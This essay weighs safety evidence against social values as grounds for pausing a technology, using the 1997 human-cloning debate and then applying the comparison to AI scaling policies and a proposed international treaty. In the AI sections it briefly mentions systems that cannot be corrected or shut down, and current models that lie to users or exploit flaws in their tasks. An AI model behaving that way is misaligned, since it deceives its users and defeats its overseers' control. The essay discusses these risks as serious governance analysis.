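# Safety Evidence and Social Values as Grounds for Pausing a Technology

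## What it means to pause a technology, and on what grounds

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep from a cell of an adult animal. Within days, the President of the United States was trying to prevent human cloning. One reason to prevent it was safety, since nearly all the attempts with sheep had failed and a cloned child might well die or be severely malformed. Another was that many people thought it wrong to make children this way, even if it could be done safely. A society can pause a technology because it is dangerous, because people consider it wrong, or for both reasons. The choice of grounds affects who may order the pause, what evidence counts, and when the pause ends.

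### Dolly and the ninety days

Dolly the sheep was seven months old when *The Observer*, a British newspaper, broke the story on 23 February. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh had made her by somatic cell nuclear transfer. In this procedure, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of a mature body cell, such as a skin cell (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's genes, and no sperm is involved. If the egg begins to divide, it becomes an embryo with the genes of the animal that supplied the body cell, and a female can carry it to birth. Dolly was in effect a later-born identical twin of an adult ewe.

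Biologists had been working with nuclei from embryonic and fetal cells for some forty years. The Roslin group used cells from an adult, which are already specialized, and in one of 277 attempts got the genes of such a cell to direct development from the beginning.

The same procedure could serve two purposes with human cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a womb so that a child will be born. In research cloning, scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it, and nobody intends a pregnancy. The alarm in 1997 was almost entirely about the birth of cloned children.

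The *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997), issued on 4 March, barred federal funding for cloning people. It closed a gap in earlier rules, which already kept federal money away from much research on human embryos but did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not bind every agency. Clinton told a reporter that morning that, as far as he knew, the government was not paying for any human cloning, so the order did not stop an existing project. In the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, Harold Varmus, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said the President wanted to reassure the public and give his advisers time to think.

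The President could prohibit federal funding for human cloning, but he could only ask private funders to hold off. In *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) urged foundations, universities and companies to wait until his advisers and "our entire Nation have had a real chance to understand and debate" the ethics. His prepared remarks focused on faith, family and the uniqueness of each life. He did not mention the physical risk to a cloned child, the ground on which his advisers reached agreement three months later.

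Those advisers were the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, and they had ninety days to report. A national bioethics commission is a panel of experts that a government appoints to advise it on moral questions in medicine and biology. The President chose all eighteen members of this one, which was already working on two other subjects when the news about Dolly broke, according to the White House's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission*. Wolf, Charo and colleagues, in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, count five major federal commissions since 1974. Their members have come from law, philosophy and theology as well as medicine and the sciences. The commissions hear witnesses, order papers from scholars and publish recommendations.

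Advisory commissions cannot make law. When President Clinton received the cloning report on 9 June 1997, he sent Congress a draft bill the same day, but Congress had to decide whether to pass it. A commission's advice can still have lasting influence. American rules on research with human subjects are still based on the Belmont Report, which the commission of the 1970s wrote. But commissions depend on politicians to keep operating. Wolf and colleagues describe an advisory committee of the late 1980s that stopped work because the twelve legislators overseeing it could not agree on how to fill a vacancy. When Wolf and colleagues wrote, the United States had had no commission since 2017.

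### Refusals, requests, moratoria and bans

People in 1997 used the words for a halt loosely. Clinton called his order on funding a "prohibition" in the title of his memorandum and a ban in his remarks to the press, and his commission later called it a moratorium. The differences matter because each kind of halt binds different people and ends in a different way.

A refusal of funds binds only those who want the government's money. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Legal and Policy Considerations* includes an estimate by W. Bruce Currie, a biologist at Cornell University, that at least ten American fertility clinics had the technology to attempt cloning. A clinic that relies on patients' fees would be little affected by a refusal of federal funds. A government can extend its influence a little by attaching conditions to its funding. In the 1980s, the US government gave institutions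 money for gene therapy work only if nobody there tried the therapy on a person before a special body had reviewed it, and the commission judged compliance excellent.

A voluntary halt is not binding, though it may hold well among people who care what their colleagues think. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission saw real merits in one. Scientists resist it less than they resist a law, and it is hard to challenge in court because constitutional rights apply against the government, not against a professional society. Its weakness was that people could decline to join. The American Medical Association had told the commission that attempts to clone people were unacceptable medical practice. The professional societies in the infertility field had not said this, and their members were the ones whose patients might ask for cloning.

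A moratorium, or pause, is a halt intended to be temporary, with an end date, a review or a condition for lifting it. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. The distinction does not depend on whether anyone is compelled. Clinton's request to private laboratories was a voluntary moratorium, but a legislature can also enact a moratorium with prison terms attached. Clinton's order on funding had no end date or scheduled review, so although it can loosely be called a moratorium, it does not strictly fit the definition.

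The President's Council on Bioethics succeeded Clinton's commission under President George W. Bush. One recommendation in its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) combined a ban on reproductive cloning with a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Council members who supported it chose a ban for reproductive cloning because they feared that settling for a moratorium might waste "our society's best chance to get a permanent ban".

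Anyone who proposes a moratorium has to say how it ends. A lifting condition is something that must be true before the moratorium can end, such as that cloned monkeys grow up healthy or that a legislature has debated the matter and voted. A sunset clause is cruder because it makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, regardless of what people have learned by then. The commission favored a sunset clause but conceded that the date is arbitrary and may not coincide with new evidence or new moral agreement. It also considered a standing body that would decide when to end the moratorium, and a body that would report to the legislature at a fixed time.

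A sunset clause reliably shifts the burden of proof to those who want a ban to continue, because they must win the vote again. Under an ordinary ban, people who want to proceed must persuade a legislature to repeal it, and the commission expected that too few people would ever want cloning badly enough to campaign for that.

### Starting, lifting and judging

People arguing about pausing a technology tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: what justifies starting a pause, what would justify lifting it, and who makes those judgments.

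If everybody agrees to pause the cloning of children because cloned lambs keep dying, that agreement does not commit them to allowing it once the lambs survive. Some may have thought cloning children was wrong all along, but accepted the lambs' deaths as a sufficient reason to pause for the time being. Others may change their minds during the pause, in either direction. A pause that began because of moral unease also need not last until the unease is gone, since the people who called for it may have wanted only a few years to find out whether the unease would fade.

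Clinton's request of March 1997 did not make clear when the halt would end. It was to last until the nation had had its chance to debate, but he named no date, no vote and no person who would declare the debate finished. The draft bill was clearer because it included a five-year sunset. In an unsigned note among the papers of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council, the writer counts the sunset as a strength because it would allow another look at "the science and public sentiment", and adds that opinion had already shifted on artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies.

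Science and public sentiment may both change in five years, but different people are needed to report on each. A panel of embryologists can say how many cloned calves died and why, but it has no special standing to say how much a country should mind if parents choose a child's entire genome. That question would call for a legislature, a referendum, or at least a commission that includes a philosopher and a theologian, and even then it is unclear what would count as getting the answer right. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission recognized this difficulty when it discussed a review body for cloning, noting that who appointed the members and what criteria they used would be crucial to the design.

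### Would the objection remain if the technique worked?

Safety evidence consists of findings about how likely and how severe physical harm or loss of control would be if people used the technology. One live lamb in 277 cloning attempts is an example. Social values are what a society holds to be right, dignified or worth protecting, including its moral, religious and cultural commitments. These values can weigh against a pause as well as for one. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Considerations* lists personal choice in having children, privacy and the freedom of scientific inquiry as important social values, and sets them against the fear of eugenics and of treating people as objects.

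In practice, the same speaker often raises both grounds in the same sentence. The President's Council on Bioethics offered a way to separate them in 2002. It wrote that many of those who recoil from human cloning object to "the use of a perfected cloning technology", whereas the objection from lack of safety might in time become "a vanishing objection". One can test any objection by supposing that the technique always does exactly what its users intend and physically injures nobody. If the objection would disappear, it is about safety, and if it would remain, it rests on something else, usually social values.

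The risk of deformity in a cloned child is a safety objection, because a perfect technique would by definition produce no deformed children. The objection may still be permanent. The Council argued that nobody could perfect human cloning without first running experiments on children that no ethical code would allow, so the danger might rule out cloning for good. Even if that is right, the objection is still about safety, because the test classifies objections by kind, not by how long they will last.

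Evidence that cloning is safe, such as healthy cloned lambs, would not answer the objection that it treats children as products. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who testified before the 1997 commission and later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, warned of a maker who stands above the thing he has made, "not as an equal but as a superior". If anything, better technique would strengthen this objection, since a flawless procedure would give parents exactly the genome they ordered. The Council stated the underlying value, which is that parents treat children rightly when they treat them as gifts rather than as products. Some people deny that cloning violates this value any more than genetic screening does. They may be right, but they would have to show it by arguing about what parents owe to children.

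Loss of control over an AI system means that the system pursues something its operators did not intend and that they cannot correct it or shut it down. A perfect technique would rule this out, so the objection, like the one about deformity, concerns safety. "Perfect" must include being controllable, since a system might succeed at every task it was given and still be impossible to stop. A related worry, easily confused with this one, would remain even if the technique were perfect. People might hand over to an entirely obedient machine decisions that they ought to make themselves.

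Psychological harm to a cloned child is hard to classify as either a safety concern or a matter of social values. The philosopher Hans Jonas described the fear that the later twin would look at the earlier one and feel that someone else had already lived her life. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher, had written of a child's right to an open future, and others applied the idea to cloning. This harm resembles other safety harms in that a particular child suffers it and a psychologist could in principle measure it. But perfecting the biology would not remove the concern, because a clone in perfect health might feel the harm as keenly as a sick one.

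Whether a cloned child suffers psychological harm depends partly on the values of the society she is born into. She may come to feel like a copy if her parents and teachers expect one, but she may be untroubled if they know that genes do not fix a life. The harm is real if it occurs, but the National Bioethics Advisory Commission called these concerns "quite speculative" and tied them directly to particular cultural values. The commission was also inconsistent in how it classified the harm. Its ethical chapter grouped psychological harm with physical harm, as something that might happen to the child, while its *Recommendations of the Commission* placed the same harm "beyond the issue of the safety of the procedure" and grouped it with effects on moral, religious and cultural values.

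It would be a mistake to treat a cloned child's distress purely as a matter of social values or purely as a matter of safety. Calling it a matter of social values overlooks the child. If it counts as a safety question, ending the pause requires evidence that nobody knows how to get, since animal trials can reveal a bad heart or a malformed liver but not what it is like to be someone's clone. The nearest human comparison in 1997 was with children born through other kinds of assisted reproduction. Skeptics told the commission that there was no evidence that confused family roles had harmed these children, and the commission added that nobody had studied the subject carefully. How psychological harm is classified therefore affects how long the pause lasts. If a government promises to lift a halt once cloning is safe, and counts a child's state of mind as part of safety, the promise will be much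 harder to keep than the government may realize.

Public calls to halt advanced AI, including the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, raise the same question as cloning. Some people fear that they could not control such a system, an objection that better engineering might answer. Others would not want machines to surpass them at nearly every kind of thinking, even if the machines behaved well, and engineering could not resolve that objection. Both groups can sign the same call for a halt and still disagree about when it should end.

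## The case for resting a pause on safety evidence alone

People who disagree about whether a technology is morally acceptable can still agree that it is too dangerous to use yet. A theologian may believe that cloning a child is always wrong, and a civil libertarian may believe that the state should not tell people how to reproduce. Both can accept that nobody should try cloning a child while almost every attempt to clone sheep fails. Those who would rest a pause on safety evidence alone want the law to rely on that shared reason and leave the moral dispute open.

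This kind of agreement does not require a shared moral theory. Some Americans believe it is wrong to harm a child because a child is a gift from God, and others because nobody may hurt an innocent person without a compelling reason. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) treated the conviction that harming children is wrong as a sound basis for public policy because people hold it for so many different reasons. Citizens can accept a law based on that conviction without adopting someone else's religion.

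People can also check a claim about danger. Steinbock (2006), in *Reproductive Cloning*, notes that safety arguments usually seem less subjective than other moral arguments because they draw on empirical evidence. Counting how many cloned lambs are born healthy can settle a dispute about risk, but not one about human dignity. This matters most to the people the law restrains, who can answer a finding about risk with better evidence but can do very little about a majority's distaste.

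Finally, a pause for safety has a natural end. Once the danger has gone, anyone who wants to continue the pause has to find another reason and defend it publicly. That makes it harder for a government to turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. Steinbock observes that this is why opponents who want a permanent ban are dissatisfied with safety arguments.

Safety is itself a moral ground for a pause. Every code of research ethics requires scientists to protect their subjects from undue risk, and Steinbock argues that whoever imposes a risk always owes a justification for it. Those who would rest a pause on safety evidence alone can accept this, because they need only claim that nearly everyone accepts a duty not to endanger others.

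### What the commission recommended in 1997

President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission came close to this view in its June 1997 report. It concluded that trying to create a child by somatic cell nuclear transfer was "morally unacceptable" at that time for anyone, in a laboratory or a clinic, with public or private money. The commission said its members had agreed because the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". They feared that egg donors would undergo hormonal manipulation, that the women carrying the embryos would miscarry repeatedly, and that any child who survived might have severe abnormalities. Even Dolly the sheep, who seemed normal, might have had problems that nobody had yet noticed.

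For the immediate future, the commission wanted the President to keep the halt on federal funding and to ask everyone else to comply voluntarily. It also wanted Congress to prohibit attempts to clone a child, and called it "critical" that the law include a sunset clause of three to five years. Before the law expired, an oversight body would have to report on the state of the technology and on the ethical and social issues "in light of public understandings at that time". Congress would therefore have had more than safety evidence to consider when it decided whether to renew the law.

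The National Bioethics Advisory Commission wanted no new rules on cloning human DNA sequences and cell lines, which had already helped to produce insulin for diabetics and a drug that dissolves clots after heart attacks. It would also let scientists continue cloning animals under the existing rules on humane treatment. The Commission had reason to spell this out, because it had found bills in South Carolina and New York whose wording might have accidentally banned research on cloned cells.

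The exemption for animals also matters to a pause based on safety, because experiments on sheep and cattle were the main source of evidence on whether the danger had passed. The commission wrote that "time is an ally", but time helps only if those experiments continue. A law that stopped them would have left everyone as ignorant in 2002 as they were in 1997, and Congress would have had no better basis for lifting the halt.

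Fertility clinics could not have begun cloning as soon as the prohibition was lifted, because the first attempts would have had to take place in research trials with independent review and informed consent. In the meantime, the commission asked the government and everyone else to keep debating the moral questions, so that the country would have a long-term policy ready if scientists ever solved the safety problem. It also asked federal agencies to teach the public more about genetics, since some of the alarm came from mistaken beliefs, such as that cloning would produce a fully grown adult at once.

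The commission said that effects on the moral, religious and cultural values of society, together with the more speculative psychological harms, "may be enough to justify continued prohibitions in the future", but that people needed more time to discuss and evaluate them. Whether the nation would eventually allow cloning or ban it for good was "an open question". On the view that a pause should rest on safety alone, the prohibition should end when the danger does. The commission departed from that view because it justified the 1997 halt on safety grounds but accepted that social values might be a reason to continue it.

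The commission examined an option that relied more purely on safety evidence. Congress could have extended the federal protections for research subjects to all research in the country, without passing any law about cloning. A scientist who wanted to clone a child would then have needed approval from an institutional review board, a local committee that weighs a study's risks and benefits and checks that subjects consent. No board could easily have approved such a study in 1997. If the results in animals had improved, a board could have approved one without waiting for Congress to vote.

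The commission liked that this option was flexible and would also cover the next alarming technology. But critics said the boards were overworked, had conflicts of interest and lacked expertise in new techniques. A clinic could also have avoided review by calling its work treatment instead of research.

Federal advisers already handled inherited changes to human DNA in roughly this way. The National Institutes of Health committee that reviewed such work said it would "not at present entertain proposals" for it. In 1985 an advocacy group, the Council for Responsible Genetics, urged an outright ban, but the committee kept its wording, which left it free to consider a good proposal if one ever came. Germany and Denmark made the procedure a crime.

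### Why the members could agree on safety

Critics of the report complained that the commission had avoided the moral questions. Steinbock replies that it faced them but failed to agree, which is unsurprising because its members differed so much and had only ninety days. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the commission and was president of Princeton University, made a similar point in his letter to Clinton. He wrote that no ethical theory is accepted by everyone, that Americans belong to different religious and moral traditions, and that they are inclined to leave an act to individual conscience if it harms nobody else and there is no moral consensus about it.

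That helps explain why safety was different. If cloning harmed nobody, Shapiro's principle would let people choose it for as long as the moral disagreement lasted. But a serious risk of a malformed child means that cloning is not harmless, whatever one thinks about dignity or the family.

The religious testimony also supported basing a pause on safety. Some of the religious thinkers whom the National Bioethics Advisory Commission consulted held that cloning a person always violates human dignity. Others thought cloning could be justified in some circumstances if scientists perfected the procedure. The second group had no reason to support a permanent ban, but could accept a temporary one while the procedure was dangerous. The commission's members also knew that the Constitution does not allow a policy whose only motive is religious belief.

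Constitutional law gave the commission a further reason to rely on safety evidence. The Supreme Court has protected decisions about having children as a fundamental right, and a government that limits such a right needs a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn law. In 1997 it was unclear whether the courts would count cloning as procreation. If they did, the commission expected judges to apply the strictest standard to arguments about speculative psychological and social harms. It was more confident about physical danger, which it wrote in its opening chapter "is sufficient" to justify a prohibition even if cloning were a fundamental right, although in the final chapter it wrote "might be sufficient".

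Still, not quite everyone agreed on safety. In a paper for the commission, the philosopher Dan Brock reported an argument some people made that parents may already conceive a child they know could inherit a serious disease, so there was little reason for the law to be stricter about cloning if its risks were no greater. John Robertson, a law professor, argued that a cloned child would not exist without the procedure, so the attempt could count as an experiment for the child's own benefit.

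The commission replied that Robertson's reasoning would excuse any amount of suffering, as long as the child would otherwise never have been conceived. It added that Derek Parfit, the philosopher who had posed the underlying problem, did not accept that conclusion either. Parfit thought parents had a strong moral reason to have a different child without the burden if they could. The commission did not directly answer the comparison with inherited disease. So even the claim that a dangerous procedure harms the child depends on a philosophical question, though few people needed to settle that question before agreeing that the first attempts should wait.

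### Thresholds at the AI companies

Some AI developers have written conditional halts into their policies. These developers name a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without better protection. One example is the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developers test their models and promise to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches the threshold.

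Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the policy rested on the principle of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a given capability level, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

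This pledge relied more purely on safety than the commission's report did. The pause would start when tests showed a danger that the company lacked adequate protection against, and end when the company had built that protection. The pledge set no date, required no public debate before work could resume, and did not depend on whether people ought to build machines of that ability. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and reported that the costs to the company were reasonable.

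OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Users might do damage with a model that reaches the High threshold, so OpenAI does not deploy one until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could be dangerous while it is still inside the company, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

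In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had paused some of its training, was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

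Safety is an attractive ground for a pause because people can check claims about it, and the thresholds were meant to provide such claims. Checking was harder than Anthropic had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

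Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When in doubt about a threshold, the company applied the stricter safeguards. That is a reasonable way for a company to govern itself, but Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

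### What the 2026 rewrite did to Anthropic's pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Under the old one, it had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that keeping this promise could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the protections for very capable models alone.

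The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

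This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that people who worry about AI tend to fear most. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. The news site Firstpost quoted it as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that without a policy. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had the appendix on competitors.

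Anthropic weakened the pledge because of what other companies might do and how slowly governments had acted, not because anyone had shown its models to be safe. One can defend this on safety grounds, since the danger to society depends on every developer and a pause by one might not reduce it. But then the relevant evidence includes forecasts about competitors, which testing a model cannot supply. The rule comes to depend on judgments about business and politics, so it loses the advantage that anyone could check it.

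### A halt argued from the chance of extinction

If one company cannot pause alone, an obvious answer is to stop all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft treaty to do this in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence everywhere.

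Their argument starts from the claim that many experts think there is around a 10% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction. Governments and industries already take strict precautions against risks, such as those from nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, so accepting a 10% risk from AI would be inconsistent. Members of the institute think the danger is much greater. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. But the argument for the treaty is meant to work even for readers who think the danger is smaller than that.

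Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, also explain why governments should not wait for a clearer warning. Nobody has a reliable method for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Stopping would also be harder by then. If a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control every use of it, but before it exists they only have to prevent its training. Scher and colleagues conclude that the limits should be conservative and come early. Anthropic's original policy, by contrast, let development continue until tests showed that a model was approaching a threshold.

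The treaty would regulate training runs by their size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they take. It would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. To make evasion difficult, the treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

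The treaty would also restrict research. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need only about 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and someone could then train it without any monitoring. The 1997 commission, by contrast, protected animal research. Cloning a sheep produces evidence about the danger to children without putting a child in danger, whereas the drafters think research that makes AI more capable brings the danger closer.

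The halt would have no fixed end and might last for decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Lifting it might also require a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters cite the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also calls for "strong public buy-in", but their list does not include public approval.

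The 10% is weaker evidence than the commission had. Another laboratory can try to repeat the result of one live lamb in 277 attempts, but the chance of extinction comes from asking experts for estimates, which no one can check in advance. In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues also cite observable failures, such as models that lie to their users or exploit flaws in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. These failures show that developers do not fully control present systems, but they do not yield a probability of extinction.

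Still, the case does not depend much on the exact figure. If societies refuse risks that are hundreds of times smaller and would kill far fewer people, then a one-in-a-thousand chance would also be too high. A critic would have to argue that the probability is tiny, that the halt would not reduce it, or that the benefits of superintelligence are worth the risk.

### Who has to prove what

In 1997, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission began with the presumption that Americans are free to act unless someone can give a good reason to stop them, which put the burden of proof on the government. The results in sheep were enough to meet that burden. It then fell on anyone who wanted to clone a child, until the sunset date, when it returned to supporters of the ban. A doctor can usually justify a risky new treatment by pointing to a sick patient who may benefit, but in cloning nobody is at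 risk until the doctor makes the attempt. The commission did not demand proof of perfect safety, since that standard would stop almost every new treatment.

Anthropic took on a similar burden in October 2024, when it stopped relying on fixed tests and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. But the company largely judges for itself whether it has met that burden. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers may criticize it publicly but cannot overrule it. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. By contrast, people who wanted to clone a child would have had to persuade Congress, or at least wait for its ban to end.

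Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers create anyway, although its board and the trust that oversees it must approve. In 1997 the commission probably would not have accepted this argument from a fertility clinic whose rival was about to clone a child, because the clinic's own patient would still have faced the full risk. The argument is stronger for AI, where a catastrophe could reach everyone whichever company caused it. But it shows only that a pause by one company might do little good, and the models may still be just as dangerous.

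The treaty places the heaviest burden on those who want to proceed. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. If researchers never reach that point, the halt continues, whereas the commission's prohibition would have lapsed unless Congress acted. The proposals differ partly because a mistake with AI could do far more harm. Congress could have passed a new ban after a disastrous attempt at cloning, though too late for that child, but nobody could pass one after human extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their caution has drawbacks, including that people would have to do without useful AI, perhaps for decades.

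## The case for resting a pause on social values

Many opponents of human cloning would still object if every cloned child were healthy. A government that halts cloning only because it is dangerous does not address their objection, and its reason for the halt will no longer apply once the technique is safe. Those who would base a pause on social values want the law to state the objection people actually have, even though it is harder to prove.

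It is hard to say how common that objection is. In a 2014 Gallup survey of 1,028 American adults, marital infidelity was the only item on the list that people found less morally acceptable than human cloning. The Witherspoon Council, a private group of scholars, cited this result in *The Case Against Cloning-to-Produce-Children* (2015), published in The New Atlantis. Americans clearly thought cloning was wrong, but the ranking doesn't show whether they were concerned that cloned babies might be deformed or that people would be designing their children.

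In January 2002, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the United States ban reproductive cloning for at least five years. The panel said it based its opposition on science and medicine, and it called for a broad ethical debate so that the public would be ready if cloning ever became medically safe. The President's Council on Bioethics took up that debate six months later in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*. The Council made its own argument about safety, but most of its moral case assumed, for the sake of argument, that cloning worked. A member of the Council's staff explained, in an account for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, that this was "to get past technical matters that are subject to change".

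### What the Council thought was wrong with cloning a child

The Council saw some merit in the case for cloning, which could, for example, allow a man who produces no sperm to have a biologically related child. But the Council thought defenders of cloning treated having a child as the parents' right and gave too little thought to the child, who has no say in the matter.

The Council's central objection was that cloning would turn procreation into manufacture. Parents can already decide whether to have a child, but cloning would also let them choose the child's genome. The Council meant that parents who had ordered a particular genome might come to expect what they had ordered, not that clones would be factory-made or less than human. Even a few such births worried the Council, because a society that accepted them would be learning to think of children as made to order.

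Many people who might want cloning do not want to design a child. The philosopher Allen Buchanan wrote of a student who said she would consider cloning if it were perfectly safe and she wanted a child but had no partner. She would rather have a child with only her own DNA than use a stranger's sperm. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) quotes the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who held that what matters is whether parents love and raise a cloned child as they would any other. The Council agreed that parents might well love a cloned child, but it thought cloning would encourage people to see children as their parents' projects. Nobody had cloned a child, so the Council had no evidence for this prediction.

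Parents who test embryos for disease or choose a child's sex already accept their children only on certain conditions. The Council admitted this but replied that cloning would give parents far more control, since it fixes the whole genome. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, and someone who is comfortable with testing embryos may not see why the line should be drawn at cloning.

The Council also worried about the child's sense of identity. A clone could look at the person she came from and see how she might age, which diseases she might inherit and perhaps how she would die. Identical twins also share a genome and seem unharmed by this, but they are born together, so neither can compare herself with a twin who has already lived her life. The law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh was unconvinced, pointing out that twins who grow up together constantly learn about the traits and talents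 that go with their genes, and still become distinct people.

Kass thought that everybody, including defenders of cloning, knows genes have something to do with identity. He pointed out that these defenders insisted nobody should clone an adult without consent. If a clone of Michael Jordan would be a different person, he asked, why should Jordan mind if someone grew one from a scrap of his skin? It is a good question, though Jordan might object simply because he did not want a close relative created without his consent.

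Only some members of the Council feared a new eugenics, by which they mainly meant parents trying to improve their descendants, not governments breeding citizens. A doctor treating a disease can aim at health, but nobody has a comparable standard for a better human being. When the law professor John Robertson proposed letting parents act to give a child "good chances in life", Kass replied that being over eight feet tall would probably give a child very good chances.

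The hardest case for the Council was inherited disease. If both parents carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, each child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. A clone of either parent would be a healthy carrier. The Council called the child's health the strongest reason for cloning, but said that a few sympathetic cases did not justify the harm it might do. The Witherspoon group answered more practically in The New Atlantis that the couple could use donated eggs or sperm, or test their embryos, instead of cloning. Embryo testing is an awkward suggestion for the group, though, because it also had moral objections to discarding embryos.

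Cloning would also confuse family relations. A woman could give birth to her own genetic twin, and the child's grandparents would be its genetic parents. The Council imagined a mother's teenage clone coming to look just like the woman her father had fallen in love with. One could answer that whoever gives birth to a child is its mother, and that many adopted children live happily with no biological tie to their parents. The Council accepted that adoption often works well, but noted that many adopted children go to great lengths to find their biological parents. It called its own fears about families "highly speculative", which makes them a weak basis for a permanent ban.

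Finally, the Council argued that a society that permits cloning takes part in it, and so must ask what kind of society it wants to be. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe had asked the same question and reached the opposite conclusion, that a society that bans unconventional ways of having children merely because they defy tradition "risks sterilizing a significant part of its capacity to grow".

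Some people said that cloning was only a small step beyond existing practices. The Council replied that the similarity might be a reason to reconsider those practices. This argument is logically fair but risky to make to the public, because someone who is sure that in vitro fertilization is fine and accepts that cloning resembles it may conclude that cloning is fine too.

### Wrongs that do no measurable harm

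The Council did not want to reduce these objections to a list of harms. "People can be mistreated or done an injustice whether they know it or not," it wrote. A landlord who reads his lodger's diary while she is out, puts it back and never tells anyone has wronged her, even though she suffers nothing. The Council thought cloning wrongs a child in a similar way, because parents who choose her entire genome claim a power over her that nobody should have over an equal, even if she grows up healthy and content. No medical examination or psychological study could detect this wrong, because it lies in what the parents did.

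The Council can also use this to answer Robertson, who argued that cloning cannot harm a child who would not otherwise exist. One could accept his argument and still believe that the child's parents wronged her, because she, like the lodger, could have a complaint without being worse off.

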